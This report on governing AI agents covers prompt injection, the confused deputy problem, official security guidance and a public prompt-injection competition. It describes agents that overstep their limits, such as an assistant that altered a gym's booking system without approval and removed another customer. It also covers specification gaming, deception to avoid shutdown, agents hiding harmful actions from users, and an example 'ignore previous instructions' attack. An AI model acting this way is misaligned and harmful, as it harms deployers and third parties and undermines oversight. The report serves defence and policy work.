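# Governing AI agents: evidence on cybersecurity, cross-border risk and uneven adoption

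## What AI agents are and what governing them involves

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a goal, choosing and carrying out actions through software tools such as a web browser, an email account or a payment system. The person who sets the goal doesn't have to specify the steps. An agentic AI system consists of one or more agents and their tools, memory, data sources and permissions. Companies use these systems to write software, answer customers and handle internal requests, and governments have begun to issue guidance and rules for them. Those rules and guidance have to address security failures, harm and conflict that cross borders, and large differences in who uses agents and how well those users are protected.

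AI agents have no generally accepted definition, as Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance for organisations that deploy agents. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) counted a product as an agent if it could do most of a task independently, work towards a broad objective through at least three tool calls of its own, change things on a computer, and handle loosely specified or new tasks. Products also had to be publicly available and have a certain reach to be included. Of 95 candidates, 30 qualified at the end of 2025, and 24 of those had appeared or gained major agentic features within the previous two years.

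### One task, step by step

Suppose an accounts clerk tells an agent to pay this month's invoice from a packaging supplier if it matches the contract. The agent's software passes that sentence to the model, along with the company's standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns a short plan and a request to search the mailbox. The software runs the search and adds the invoice to the text the model receives next. The model then requests the contract, compares the two and finds a delivery surcharge that is not in the contract. It changes the plan, searches for an email in which someone agreed to the surcharge, finds one and prepares the payment. If the company requires approval for payments, the process stops there until the clerk confirms. The payment tool then reports success, and the model writes a closing message.

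*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop as planning, acting, reflecting and improving. The number of steps affects reliability. An industry leader interviewed for *Governing AI Agents* (Mohanty, 2026), a working paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, put the negative impact at the probability of error times the number of steps. That is a fair approximation for short chains. If each step fails independently 1% of the time, a 50-step task has about a 39% chance of containing at least one error. The true figure may be lower if the agent notices and repairs its mistakes, or higher if one mistake leads to others.

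A chatbot that only returns text would answer the same request with a checklist or a draft email, and the clerk would do the rest. Chatbots usually cause harm when a person acts on what they produce, as Staufer and colleagues point out, whereas an agent can cause harm directly. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent both answers questions and acts on websites from the same chat window, so users may not foresee which requests will lead it to act.

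### The parts that matter for risk

The table combines IMDA's description of an agent's components with weaknesses identified in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and five other cybersecurity agencies.

| Part | What it is | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The language model that interprets the situation and selects the next action | It invents a stock figure, and later steps order goods on the strength of it |
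| Tools | Functions the model can call, from a file search to control of a whole computer | A tool sends back text that contains hostile instructions |
| Memory | Stored information that the system feeds back to the model | Sensitive data from one session remain available in the next |
| Permissions | What other systems let the agent read, change or spend | A calendar assistant can open everyone's meetings, not only its user's |
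| Identity | The credentials by which other systems recognise the agent | A thief with a stolen key acts under the agent's name |
| Sub-agents | Further agents that take on part of the job | One agent accepts a compromised partner's output without checking it |

The damage a failure can do depends on the agent's permitted actions and on its autonomy, meaning how much it may do before a person has to approve or can intervene. These two factors vary separately. In IMDA's example of a software engineering agent, one version may search any file freely but change nothing, while another may browse the web and modify files but needs human approval at each step.

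Staufer and colleagues grade autonomy from level 1, where the user directs the work, to level 5, where the user only observes. Browser agents were at levels 4 and 5. Two of the five browser agents, including Perplexity's Comet, gave users no way to take part once a task had started. Business platforms often moved up the scale after launch. Staff configured an agent step by step, but a new email or database change could then trigger it with nobody involved. Level numbers mean different things in different papers. Lazer and colleagues use a scale from 0 to 4 that grades the system's abilities rather than the user's role.

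### Four security concepts

In a prompt injection attack, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent follows them. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, an official at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruitment system that scores CVs. A candidate adds hidden text telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview.

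The weakness exists because a language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and predicts what comes next, without separating the two. A database can keep commands apart from data, which properly fixes SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. Developers can make attacks on language models harder by marking which passages are data or training the model to give instructions priority, but David C thinks a complete fix may never come.

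Injection is dangerous mainly because of what the agent is allowed to do, which is an old problem in computing. A confused deputy is a trusted program with wide access that someone tricks into doing what they lack the access to do themselves. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, at the computing company Tymshare. The compiler had permission to write to its home folder, where it kept usage statistics. It also let users name a file for debugging output. One user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder, and the compiler overwrote it.

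Hardy attributed the problem to the compiler having authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and no way to keep them apart. An agent that reads a stranger's email while holding its employer's payment rights is in much the same position. Hardy could solve the problem by tying each use of authority to a specific file. But David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable deputy" and advises designers to plan for the worst that an attacker with direct access to its tools could do.

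Least privilege, the rule that a user or program gets only the access its task requires, limits that worst case. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the classic statement of the rule in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. IMDA observes, for example, that a coding assistant that already has the current software documentation may not need to search the open web. The rule is harder to apply to agents than to conventional programs because an agent's designers do not know in advance every action it will take. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put this problem to the public as an open question in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). One partial answer, which David C takes from an exchange between two other people, is to lower an agent's privileges to those of whoever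 wrote the text it is processing. An agent reading strangers' emails would then lose access to sensitive tools.

A sandbox is a computing environment meant to be isolated from other systems and the internet. A company might let an agent run untested code inside one so that a faulty script could delete temporary files but not the customer database. In practice the isolation is often partial, because an agent with no outside connection can do little useful work. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of sandboxing or similar isolation for only 9 of the 30 agents they studied.

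### Three risks and how they connect

Security exposure is the possibility that an agent gives outsiders a way into systems or data, or alters, exposes or disrupts them without authorization. Cross-border risk covers harm, dependence or conflict that arises when an agent's developer, deployer and victims are under the jurisdiction of different states. The developer builds the model or agent, and the deployer puts it into use. Uneven adoption means large differences in who uses agents regularly and in how well those users are protected.

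US companies made 21 of the 30 agents in the index and Chinese companies made 5. Almost all of the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. A deployer outside the US and China will therefore usually depend on a foreign supplier for the model, which is the part of the system it can inspect least.

Mohanty gives a hypothetical example that combines all three risks. A bank uses one agent to verify new customers, another to approve credit and a third to transfer money. A foreign attacker exploits a flaw in the verification agent and creates accounts with false credentials. The credit agent accepts the verification and approves loans, and the transfer agent pays them out, so the attacker needs to exploit only one agent. The money leaves through cross-border channels, and customers' identity data end up on servers abroad.

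A poorly protected adopter can thus become the entry point for an attack whose effects reach other countries. Protection is likely to vary because agent-building platforms such as Zapier and Salesforce generally offer safeguards as optional modules. A large bank can employ people to configure and test these modules, but a small firm or local authority using the same product may not be able to. Avoiding agents also has drawbacks. *Agent Security RFI*, a submission to a US government consultation, warns that adoption may either stall through excessive caution or continue unchecked until a serious breach forces a correction.

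### Attacked, used or overstepping

An agent can become involved in harm in three ways, which call for different remedies.

An outsider may attack an agent that is doing legitimate work. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a phishing email whose hidden instructions lead an email-monitoring agent to download malware. In such cases the deployer is a victim, and the main defences are limiting what the agent can access and checking what it reads.

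An attacker may instead use an agent as a tool. Mohanty cites Anthropic's November 2025 account of a Chinese state-sponsored group that used the company's coding agent, Claude Code, to run an espionage campaign. The attackers controlled the agent, so tighter permissions on the victim's own agents would not have addressed the problem. The developer can look for misuse and close accounts, and the target needs ordinary cyber defence.

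An agent may also overstep its task with no attacker involved. For example, an agent told to maximise a server's uptime might disable security updates because they require restarts. Engineers call it specification gaming when an agent meets its stated goal but defeats the goal's purpose. An agent can overstep without breaking a technical rule. In one of Mohanty's examples, an agent without email access relays a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation, which its permissions allow.

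US officials draw part of the same distinction. According to Quantum Zeitgeist's *NIST CAISI Issues Request for Information on Securing AI Agent Systems*, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation separated hostile input and tampered models from harmful behaviour that occurs without malicious input.

The cases can be hard to tell apart afterwards. If an agent deletes a set of records, the log may show a trusted identity using valid permissions, whether the cause was a hidden instruction, a stolen key or the agent's own plan, so investigators need the text the agent read as well as the list of its actions. The cases can also overlap, as when a criminal's agent plants instructions for a company's agent to find.

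### Who can govern an agent

Developers have the earliest influence. They train the model, build in refusals and safeguards, test the product and can watch for misuse on their own services. Outsiders often cannot tell how thoroughly they do this. Of the 30 agents in the index, 25 had no published internal safety results and 23 had no information on third-party testing.

Deployers choose the task, grant permissions, connect tools, keep logs and decide where a person must approve. Dayos, a software company described in IMDA's guidance, sorted its internal IT requests by severity, reversibility and the feasibility of human review. Its agent resolves the simplest 60%, including password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does not handle the remaining 10%, such as security changes. Human approval has limits,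 because people who review a long run of good decisions tend to stop looking closely.

Developers and deployers disagree about who should be responsible for harm. Developers told Mohanty that responsibility belongs with whoever is closest to the action, since developers cannot see into their customers' systems. Deployers replied that developers design the safeguards and set the terms of use. Both are partly right, because developers cannot anticipate every use and deployers cannot examine the model.

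States can settle such disputes through liability law. They can also require incident reports, set standards, fund testing and prosecute attackers. The Reserve Bank of India has suggested that the financial firms it regulates should remain liable for customers' losses. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents to the US consultation saw a role for government in practical guidance, information-sharing and standards. Most agreed that established security principles still apply but need adapting to agents.

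A single state has little power over a developer or attacker abroad, but states can work together to issue guidance, test products, share threat information and negotiate rules of conduct. The AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, for instance, have jointly evaluated data leakage by agents, according to Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026*.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

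A threat analysis uses an agent's design to identify what could go wrong. It can establish that a path to harm exists, as in the bank scenario, but not how often anyone takes it. A controlled test, or evaluation, can show that an attack succeeds or a behaviour occurs under stated conditions. Applying the result to everyday use takes more care. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release on an international scientific review, reports that models can recognise deployment contexts and change their behaviour accordingly.

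Investigators can reconstruct a particular incident, such as the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, if the logs survive, but such investigations don't show how often incidents occur. Developers' reports on criminal and state misuse cover only what the companies detect, and outsiders can seldom check their findings about who carried out or directed an attack (attribution). Incident databases include more cases but miss those nobody reports.

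Surveys and usage records provide evidence of how widely agents are used. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in mid-2025, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. That figure includes trials, so it overstates regular use, and Staufer and colleagues caution that such estimates are prone to conflicts of interest and hype. Usage records capture actual behaviour, but usually only for one supplier's customers. Laws, contracts and diplomatic statements set out what companies and states must do or have promised, but other evidence is needed to show whether they comply. Public documentation can also be incomplete, so if the index lists no sandbox for a product, the developer may not have one or may not have described it.

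## Threat analysis and the official guidance built on it

Official advice on AI agents rests mostly on threat analysis. A prominent example is *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with two US agencies, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency, and with the national cybersecurity centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK. CISA (2026) announced it on 1 May 2026. The agencies address governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that build, sell or run agents. Some of their advice appeared earlier in OpenAI's *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* (2023), which recommended limits on what agents may do, human approval for consequential actions, monitoring and a dependable way to shut an agent down.

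The agencies sort the risks into five classes and illustrate each with an invented scenario. The guidance contains no incident counts or failure rates, so it does not show how common such failures are.

### Five classes of risk

Privilege risks come from the access an agent has, and organisations tend to grant too many permissions at the start. An attacker who compromises one agent can also affect any agent that fully trusts it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners also count stolen identities as a privilege risk. A secret key that never changes, or that several agents share, gives a thief lasting use of everything it opens, and detection tools tuned to normal behaviour may not detect the misuse.

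Design and configuration risks come from how an organisation sets up a system. In the agencies' example, an agent sorts customer support tickets and looks up account details. The organisation adds a scheduling component from another supplier without reviewing its access. The system checks that component's permissions once, at start-up, then relies on the stored result. An attacker who takes over the component can therefore call account-management functions that should require a fresh check each time. Weak separation between agents then lets the attacker reach billing and refunds.

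Behaviour risks cover agents that act in ways nobody intended, including the specification gaming described earlier, misread instructions and deception, such as an agent that misreports its actions to avoid a shutdown. The scenario for this class is an odd fit, however. An agent installs security updates and can write to files on every company device. A malicious insider who does not belong to the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs. The agent did what it was asked to do, but nothing checked the request against the insider's own rights, so the event could just as well be classed as a privilege risk. The five classes work as a checklist of places to look, but they overlap too much to serve as categories for counting incidents.

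Structural risks lie in the connections between agents, tools and outside services. The agencies describe a failure that cannot be traced to a single bug. It begins with a small flaw in the software that divides work among several agents. The agents keep replanning and passing vague subtasks to one another until the system runs short of resources. Some begin to return invented results, which others accept as true, and one selects a malicious tool that sends harmful instructions back into the system. Attackers can also influence which tools agents choose by publishing a malicious tool under a name close to a legitimate one. Agents also choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often.

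Accountability risks appear after something has gone wrong. Suppose a planning agent, a retrieval agent and an execution agent together approve a mistaken payment, and each has only part of the record explaining why. Investigators cannot rely on running the request again, because the same prompt may lead to different actions. Complete logs help, but they are long and repetitive. Poor accountability makes the other four kinds of failure slower to find and harder to repair.

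### Controls from design to operation

The guidance contains roughly a hundred recommended practices, arranged by stage. At the design stage, the agencies want developers to give every agent its own cryptographic identity, enter it in a registry and refuse access to any agent or key not listed there. Developers should also decide where a person can interrupt the agent's work and put overlapping safeguards at each point where information enters or leaves.

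During development, the emphasis moves to testing. Developers should attack their own agents in a sandbox and try them at different levels of autonomy, with different tools and with other agents present. They should keep earlier versions so they can restore one that behaved well. Agents must not be able to change their own privileges. An organisation deploying an agent should give it little access at first and expand that access in phases. It should also set the agent to stop and ask when uncertain, and keep it in an isolated environment where it cannot alter logs.

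Once the agent is in operation, the organisation should issue credentials that expire when a job ends and check authorisation at every request. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. For example, a request to delete audit records should wait until a person has reviewed it.

The list is not ranked by cost or effect, so it is hard to use for an organisation that can afford only ten of these measures. Some of the controls also depend on the technology they are meant to check. The agencies suggest that a second agent should compare new tasks with policy, and that redundant agents should verify each other's output. If all of them run on the same model, one hidden instruction might mislead them all. The agencies also describe input controls as a partial remedy, security tools for agents as incomplete and the relevant standards as immature. Test results can change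 with small differences in wording, and the agencies conclude that such limitations make reliable validation of an agent's security "nearly impossible".

### The advice to stay with low-risk tasks

Given those weaknesses, the agencies' most restrictive advice is that organisations "should only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks". They also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent, since dropping a low-value process or automating it by other means may be safer. They leave each organisation to decide what counts as low or high risk by classifying actions by their potential impact, likelihood and reversibility.

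This advice is hard to reconcile with the rest of the guidance. The agencies observe that agents already operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They also recommend that high-stakes actions require agreement among several agents and approval by a person, which would be unnecessary if agents were never used for such actions. In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) issued separate advice on using agents in cyber defence, which is hard to call non-sensitive work. That advice called for live monitoring, alerts and a way to halt the agent. The low-risk rule makes most sense as a default for organisations that have not yet built the other controls.

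A low-risk task can still produce a harmful action. On 10 August 2026 ABC News reported that an AI assistant had altered an Australian gym's booking system without approval to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case the next day as an example of the behaviour risks in its guidance. Booking a gym class would pass almost any test for low-risk work, but the assistant harmed a stranger through a system its user did not own. A single news report cannot establish how often this happens, but this one suggests that organisations should classify the actions an agent can take as well as the task they give it.

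### An attack on a procurement agent

The scenario for privilege risks shows how the controls work together and what an organisation gives up by using them. In it, an organisation puts an agent in charge of procurement approvals and correspondence with vendors. Approving payments is not low-risk work, so the agencies' own rule would exclude this use. A less restrictive option would be to let the agent match invoices with contracts and prepare each payment for an employee to release. The organisation would still save much of the time spent reading documents, but it could no longer make payments around the clock. Bank of Singapore divides work in a similar way, according to IMDA. Its agents extract figures from customers' financial documents and draft a memo on the source of their wealth, while employees check the figures and make the decisions.

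In the agencies' scenario, the organisation gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts to avoid delays, and never reviews that access again. Under least privilege, the agent could read contracts but not edit them, and could pay only approved vendors, which would prevent most of the later damage. But someone has to define these limits, and the agent will fail on legitimate tasks that fall outside them.

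One of IMDA's case studies describes strict limits on an agent that Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, uses for its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets which employee records the agent may use, the limits on expense claims and the maximum total transfer. A protected area of the hardware stores salaries and bank details without giving them to the agent, and blocks any action the credential does not allow. These controls make payroll less flexible, because a person must set the limits every month and a legitimate bonus that exceeds the ceiling will presumably have to wait.

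Over time, other agents in the organisation begin to rely on the procurement agent's output without checking it. The agencies recommend that agents authenticate each other, which would keep out an impostor but would not help here, because the procurement agent is genuine. Checking the original record would be more useful. For example, a stock-control agent could read the signed contract, and not just the procurement agent's summary, before it books a delivery. Each check adds a query and a delay, which undoes some of the benefit of dividing the work.

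An attacker who compromises a minor tool in an agent's workflow inherits the agent's privileges. A list of approved tools and versions, with regular checks, makes this harder. But it also delays updates and new features, and it offers little protection if the attacker compromises the supplier of an approved tool. IMDA reports that the pharmaceutical company MSD, by default, confines agents built into other suppliers' software to those suppliers' own platforms. This prevents the agents from doing tasks that span several platforms.

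Another option is to run each tool without the agent's credentials and accept only a fixed type of answer. A currency converter, for example, would receive an amount and return a number, which cannot contain hidden instructions. This works well for narrow tools, but a web search or document reader has to return free text, so the organisation must assume that some of it may be hostile.

The attacker, now in control of the tool, sends carefully worded requests that get the agent to modify contracts and approve payments, which the attacker could not do directly. This is another case of the confused deputy problem. Requiring a person's approval can stop the payments if the payment system itself enforces the requirement. An instruction in the agent's prompt is a weaker safeguard because, as IMDA warns, the agent may bypass or "forget" it.

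If the organisation pays 2,000 invoices a month and a proper check takes three minutes, approving every invoice would take 100 hours of staff time a month. Checking only the 5% with a new payee, changed bank details or an unusually large sum would cut that to five hours. The attacker would then have to find a payment that avoids every trigger, and a daily ceiling on unreviewed payments would limit the loss if one got through.

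Frequent requests also wear reviewers down. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 blog post by the identity specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, compares this with an attack in which criminals flood a person's phone with login prompts until the person taps "approve". Fisher and Galluzzo point to approved "flight plans", in which a user accepts a set of actions in advance. According to IMDA, Tencent's coding agent reads files freely, asks for approval once per session before editing them, and asks again if a previously approved command arrives with something suspicious added. IMDA also suggests measuring how often reviewers reject or change a request and how quickly they respond, which can help identify reviewers who approve everything within seconds and are probably not reading the requests.

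The scenario ends with audit logs that look normal, because a trusted agent carried out every action. The agencies recommend logs that agents cannot alter and several independent monitors that compare an agent's reports with system records. For instance, an alert could fire when someone edits a contract and changes the vendor's bank details on the same day. Monitoring needs storage and staff and produces false alarms. It also detects fraud after it happens, so the first payment may already have gone out unless the organisation holds payments for a day or two.

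The attack succeeds only because the organisation leaves several gaps open at once. Narrow permissions, an isolated tool or an enforced payment approval would each have stopped it or reduced the loss. This is a good argument for layered defences, but the scenario is a poor basis for estimating how common such attacks are. Their frequency depends on how many organisations leave the same combination of gaps, which company surveys can address better than scenarios.

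### How Singapore, NIST and OWASP approach the same risks

Singapore published its framework before NIST launched its initiative and before the six agencies issued their guidance. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a statement from the country's digital ministry, announced IMDA's framework at the World Economic Forum in Davos on 22 January. Version 1.5, published on 20 May and updated on 5 June, incorporates feedback from more than 60 companies and adds coverage of risks from interacting agents.

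OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes widely used lists of software weaknesses, released its *Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. In the US, NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) began in February.

| Guidance | Main audience | What it asks of them |
|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Government, critical infrastructure and industry | Keep agents to low-risk tasks and apply security controls at four stages |
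| IMDA framework | Organisations that deploy agents, whether their own or a supplier's | Limit risks in advance, make named people accountable, apply technical controls and inform users |
| NIST initiative | Standards bodies, protocol developers and researchers | Help to write standards and open protocols for secure agents |
| OWASP list | Developers and security teams | Check designs against ten types of weakness |

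None of the four carries a penalty, whereas the EU's AI Act is binding law. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that compliance with the Singapore framework is voluntary but that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. Voluntary guidance can still gain force indirectly if customers write it into contracts or a court uses it to judge whether a company took reasonable care. The documents are not evidence of how far companies follow the guidance.

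IMDA is more permissive than the six agencies. It asks organisations to weigh the likelihood and impact of failure, based on factors such as access to sensitive data, reversibility and task complexity, and then decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. IMDA presents Terminal 3's payroll agent as an example of good controls, although the agencies' rule would exclude it because it handles money and personal data. However, IMDA advises against using an unmodified version of OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant with permissive default settings, in systems that handle sensitive data or financial transactions.

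The case studies are the framework's most distinctive feature, but they have an obvious weakness in that the companies contributed them. Dayos, whose IT support agent appeared earlier, reports that replacing its old ticketing system took 45 days and cut licence costs by $121,000 a year. Cyber Sierra, which sells compliance software, reports that its agent reduced the work of answering security questionnaires at a Hong Kong financial institution from more than 100 hours to 15 minutes. Neither account includes an error rate or the number of attacks the controls stopped. The cases show that companies can implement such controls and keep a useful product, but not how much the controls improve safety.

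They also show that safety measures can cancel most of an agent's benefit. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents around the clock. When it built its first agent for outsiders, it had employees check users' messages before the agent received them. The check filters out hostile prompts, but the agent can answer only as fast as a person can read. The company expects to drop the step as the agent improves.

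NIST, by contrast, seeks wide adoption of agents and US leadership in the technology, and hopes to achieve both through voluntary, industry-led standards. Much of the work is still in preparation. *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that NIST's February concept paper on identity drew more than 600 formal responses. On 9 November, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks on agentic systems and defences against them, with comments open until 18 December. The taxonomy will give other standards a common vocabulary, but it does not require anyone to adopt a defence.

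OWASP's list is the most concrete of the four for a developer. Its ten entries include hijacked goals, misused tools, poisoned memory, insecure communication between agents and failures that cascade from one agent to the next. These closely match the concerns of the six agencies and IMDA, but the agreement adds less confidence than it might appear to because the documents share sources. The agencies recommend OWASP's material for threat modelling, and IMDA refers readers to an earlier OWASP catalogue of threats to agents. Specialists who read one another's work may also share blind spots.

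### Whether agents need a framework of their own

Specialists disagree mainly about how much of this is new. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage agents within their existing cybersecurity programmes. They argue that AI systems run on ordinary hardware and networks and face many of the same threats as other IT. The procurement scenario supports this view. If a conventional script held the same broad permissions, an attacker who compromised one of its plug-ins could misuse them in much the same way. The language model also makes it possible to deceive the agent with words, but giving software too much access is a familiar mistake.

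Fisher and Galluzzo make the case in more detail in NIST's August post. People hand their passwords to agents, give them keys that never expire, and run them under their own user accounts, all of which repeat old errors in identity management. OAuth 2.0, a standard that lets a user authorise a program without giving it a password, partly addresses these problems because it can issue short-lived, narrow permissions. An extension ties a token to a cryptographic key, so a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) likewise builds on existing frameworks while acknowledging that agents raise new considerations ("super intelligence" is the US government's current term for AI).

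Critics reply that these frameworks were made for people and predictable programs, and don't account for delegation, memory and chains of agents. Suppose a finance manager who may approve payments of up to €10,000 asks an agent to settle a supplier's account. The agent starts a second agent, which checks the bank details and calls the payment service. If the second agent uses the manager's login, the records will show that the manager made the payment. If it uses its own identity, the service needs a way to check whose authority the agent has and how far that authority extends. IMDA observes that current systems usually authenticate a single individual and grant fixed permissions. These systems work poorly when one agent serves several people with different rights or creates sub-agents of its own.

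Standards groups are working on this. One proposal passes the context of the original request along the whole chain, so that authority can shrink at each handover. Another lets a permission specify the details of a transaction as well as the type of access. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that agents need detailed answers from an identity infrastructure that is still maturing. That describes a gap between existing designs and what organisations have installed, and gives little support for starting again with new designs.

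A harder objection, from a reader of the NIST post, is that an agent's work can drift from what the user approved even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. An agent might pay an approved supplier a permitted sum for goods nobody ordered. Another reader argued that permissions limit what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. Several of the critics who responded to the post work for companies developing alternatives, so they have an interest in finding the present standards inadequate.

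Their point is still valid, although it applies to employees too. Companies have long relied on purchase orders, second signatures and audits because permissions alone could not prevent misuse by staff. These methods can also be applied to agents. For example, a payment system can reject any invoice without a matching order. But the methods do not transfer fully, because an agent can take thousands of actions before an auditor looks at the first, and fear of dismissal does not restrain it.

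Memory raises a different problem because conventional access control only decides whether a program may read or write a record at a given moment. An agent can read a stranger's message on Monday, store a summary and act on it three weeks later, and each access will look legitimate on its own. IMDA recommends taint tracing, an existing method of mapping how untrusted data can travel through a system. That the method already exists supports the agencies' view. But a language model blends its sources when it writes a summary, so a cautious designer has to treat the whole summary as untrusted. Over time, most of the agent's memory could become untrusted, and the organisation would have to discard useful information or accept some risk.

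The agencies come closest to agreeing with their critics on chains of agents. IMDA warns that testing each agent alone cannot predict how a group will behave. The agencies agree that analysing components separately is insufficient, and they recommend System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method that examines how control can fail in the interactions between machines, people and procedures. They also accept that governance designed for human actors does not always work for agents. They therefore argue mainly that the people who already manage access, suppliers and incidents should also manage agents, using new methods where the old ones fall short.

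The agencies have the better case on that question, because the procurement attack passed through finance systems, email and an external tool, none of which a separate AI security team would have controlled. The critics have a stronger case when agents from different companies deal with each other. A buyer's agent may then depend on a seller's agent whose permissions, memory and suppliers the buyer cannot inspect, and no single organisation's cybersecurity programme covers the whole chain.

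## Controlled tests of attacks on agents and by agents

Experiments can supply some of the success rates that the official guidance lacks. Researchers have measured how often outsiders manage to hijack an agent, how well agents carry out attacks, and how often agents exceed their instructions when nobody is attacking them.

### A public competition in prompt injection

In late 2025 Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, invited the public to try prompt injection on 13 models. Several AI developers and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, sponsored the competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts, competing for $40,000 in prizes.

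In each of the 41 scenarios, the participant controlled one piece of text, such as an email, a file or a web page, that an agent would read during an ordinary task. In 18 scenarios the agent used tools for tasks such as shopping or finance, in 15 it worked on software, and in 8 it operated a computer through the screen. In one scenario, a user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant had to get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and didn't reveal this in its final reply to the user.

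Attackers succeeded 8,648 times, or in 3.2% of attempts. The rate ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack worked in 13 of the 37 scored scenarios (35%) on Claude Opus 4.5 and in all 37 on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Deployers need both the success rate per attempt and the share of scenarios broken, because the share shows what a crowd of attackers can achieve with thousands of tries.

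These rates understate how often agents did harm, because an attack usually counted as a failure if the agent took the harmful action but revealed it to the user in its reply. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the action in about 16% of attempts and concealed it in roughly half of those cases. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5 took the action in 1% to 3% of attempts. Telling the user helps if the action can still be reversed, but a user can't reverse the leak of a file.

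In other respects the design favoured the attackers. Participants could read the agent's conversation up to that point and knew exactly which action they had to trigger. A criminal who emails a stranger's assistant usually knows neither. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their rates as an upper bound for attacks limited to a single turn. The incentives were also artificial, because participants risked nothing by failing. A criminal weighs the effort and the danger of arrest against what they could gain from a particular victim's agent, and so might spend months on a bank and almost no time on a small shop.

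Staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta helped write the study, and Anthropic's and OpenAI's models were among the most resistant. The organisers limited possible bias by hiding the models' names from participants, and most models faced 130 to 160 attackers. But participants chose their own targets, and a few skilled ones had a large influence on the results, so the broad ranking is more reliable than the exact rates.

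Resistance also depended on the type of work. On average, attacks succeeded in 4.8% of attempts on agents using tools, 3.1% on agents operating a screen and 2.5% on coding agents. Gemini 2.5 Pro was far weaker on screen tasks, where 16.2% of attacks succeeded. A company can't assume that a model will resist attacks equally well when it is moved to a different kind of job.

### What repetition does to a low success rate

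If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one success is about 63%. With a chance *p* per attempt and *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to the lowest and highest rates in the competition.

| Success per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
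|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.5) | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| 8.5% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 59% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Attempts are independent if the outcome of one does not affect the next. The competition's figures suggest that they were not. Claude Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts, or some 324 per scenario if participants had spread them evenly. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, participants should have broken about 30 of the 37 scenarios, but they broke only 13. Uneven effort may explain part of the gap. The rest is probably due to differences in difficulty, with successes concentrated in the easier scenarios. Repeated attempts against a well-protected task may therefore succeed less often than the formula predicts.

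An attack that has already worked is much more likely to succeed than an average attempt. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, those on Claude and GPT models worked again at least half the time. For Claude Opus 4.5, that is about 100 times the success rate of an average attempt.

Suppose, as an extreme case, that a criminal sends the same message to 100 companies whose agents all run on one model. There is a 1% chance that the message works on every agent and a 99% chance that it works on none. The chance of at least one break-in is then 1%, compared with 63% if each company had an independent 1% chance of a break-in. The average number of victims is one in either case, but with the shared model, any break-in hits all 100 companies. Shared models thus make the harm rarer but larger, which is a concern because almost all the agents that Staufer and colleagues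 examined relied on three model families.

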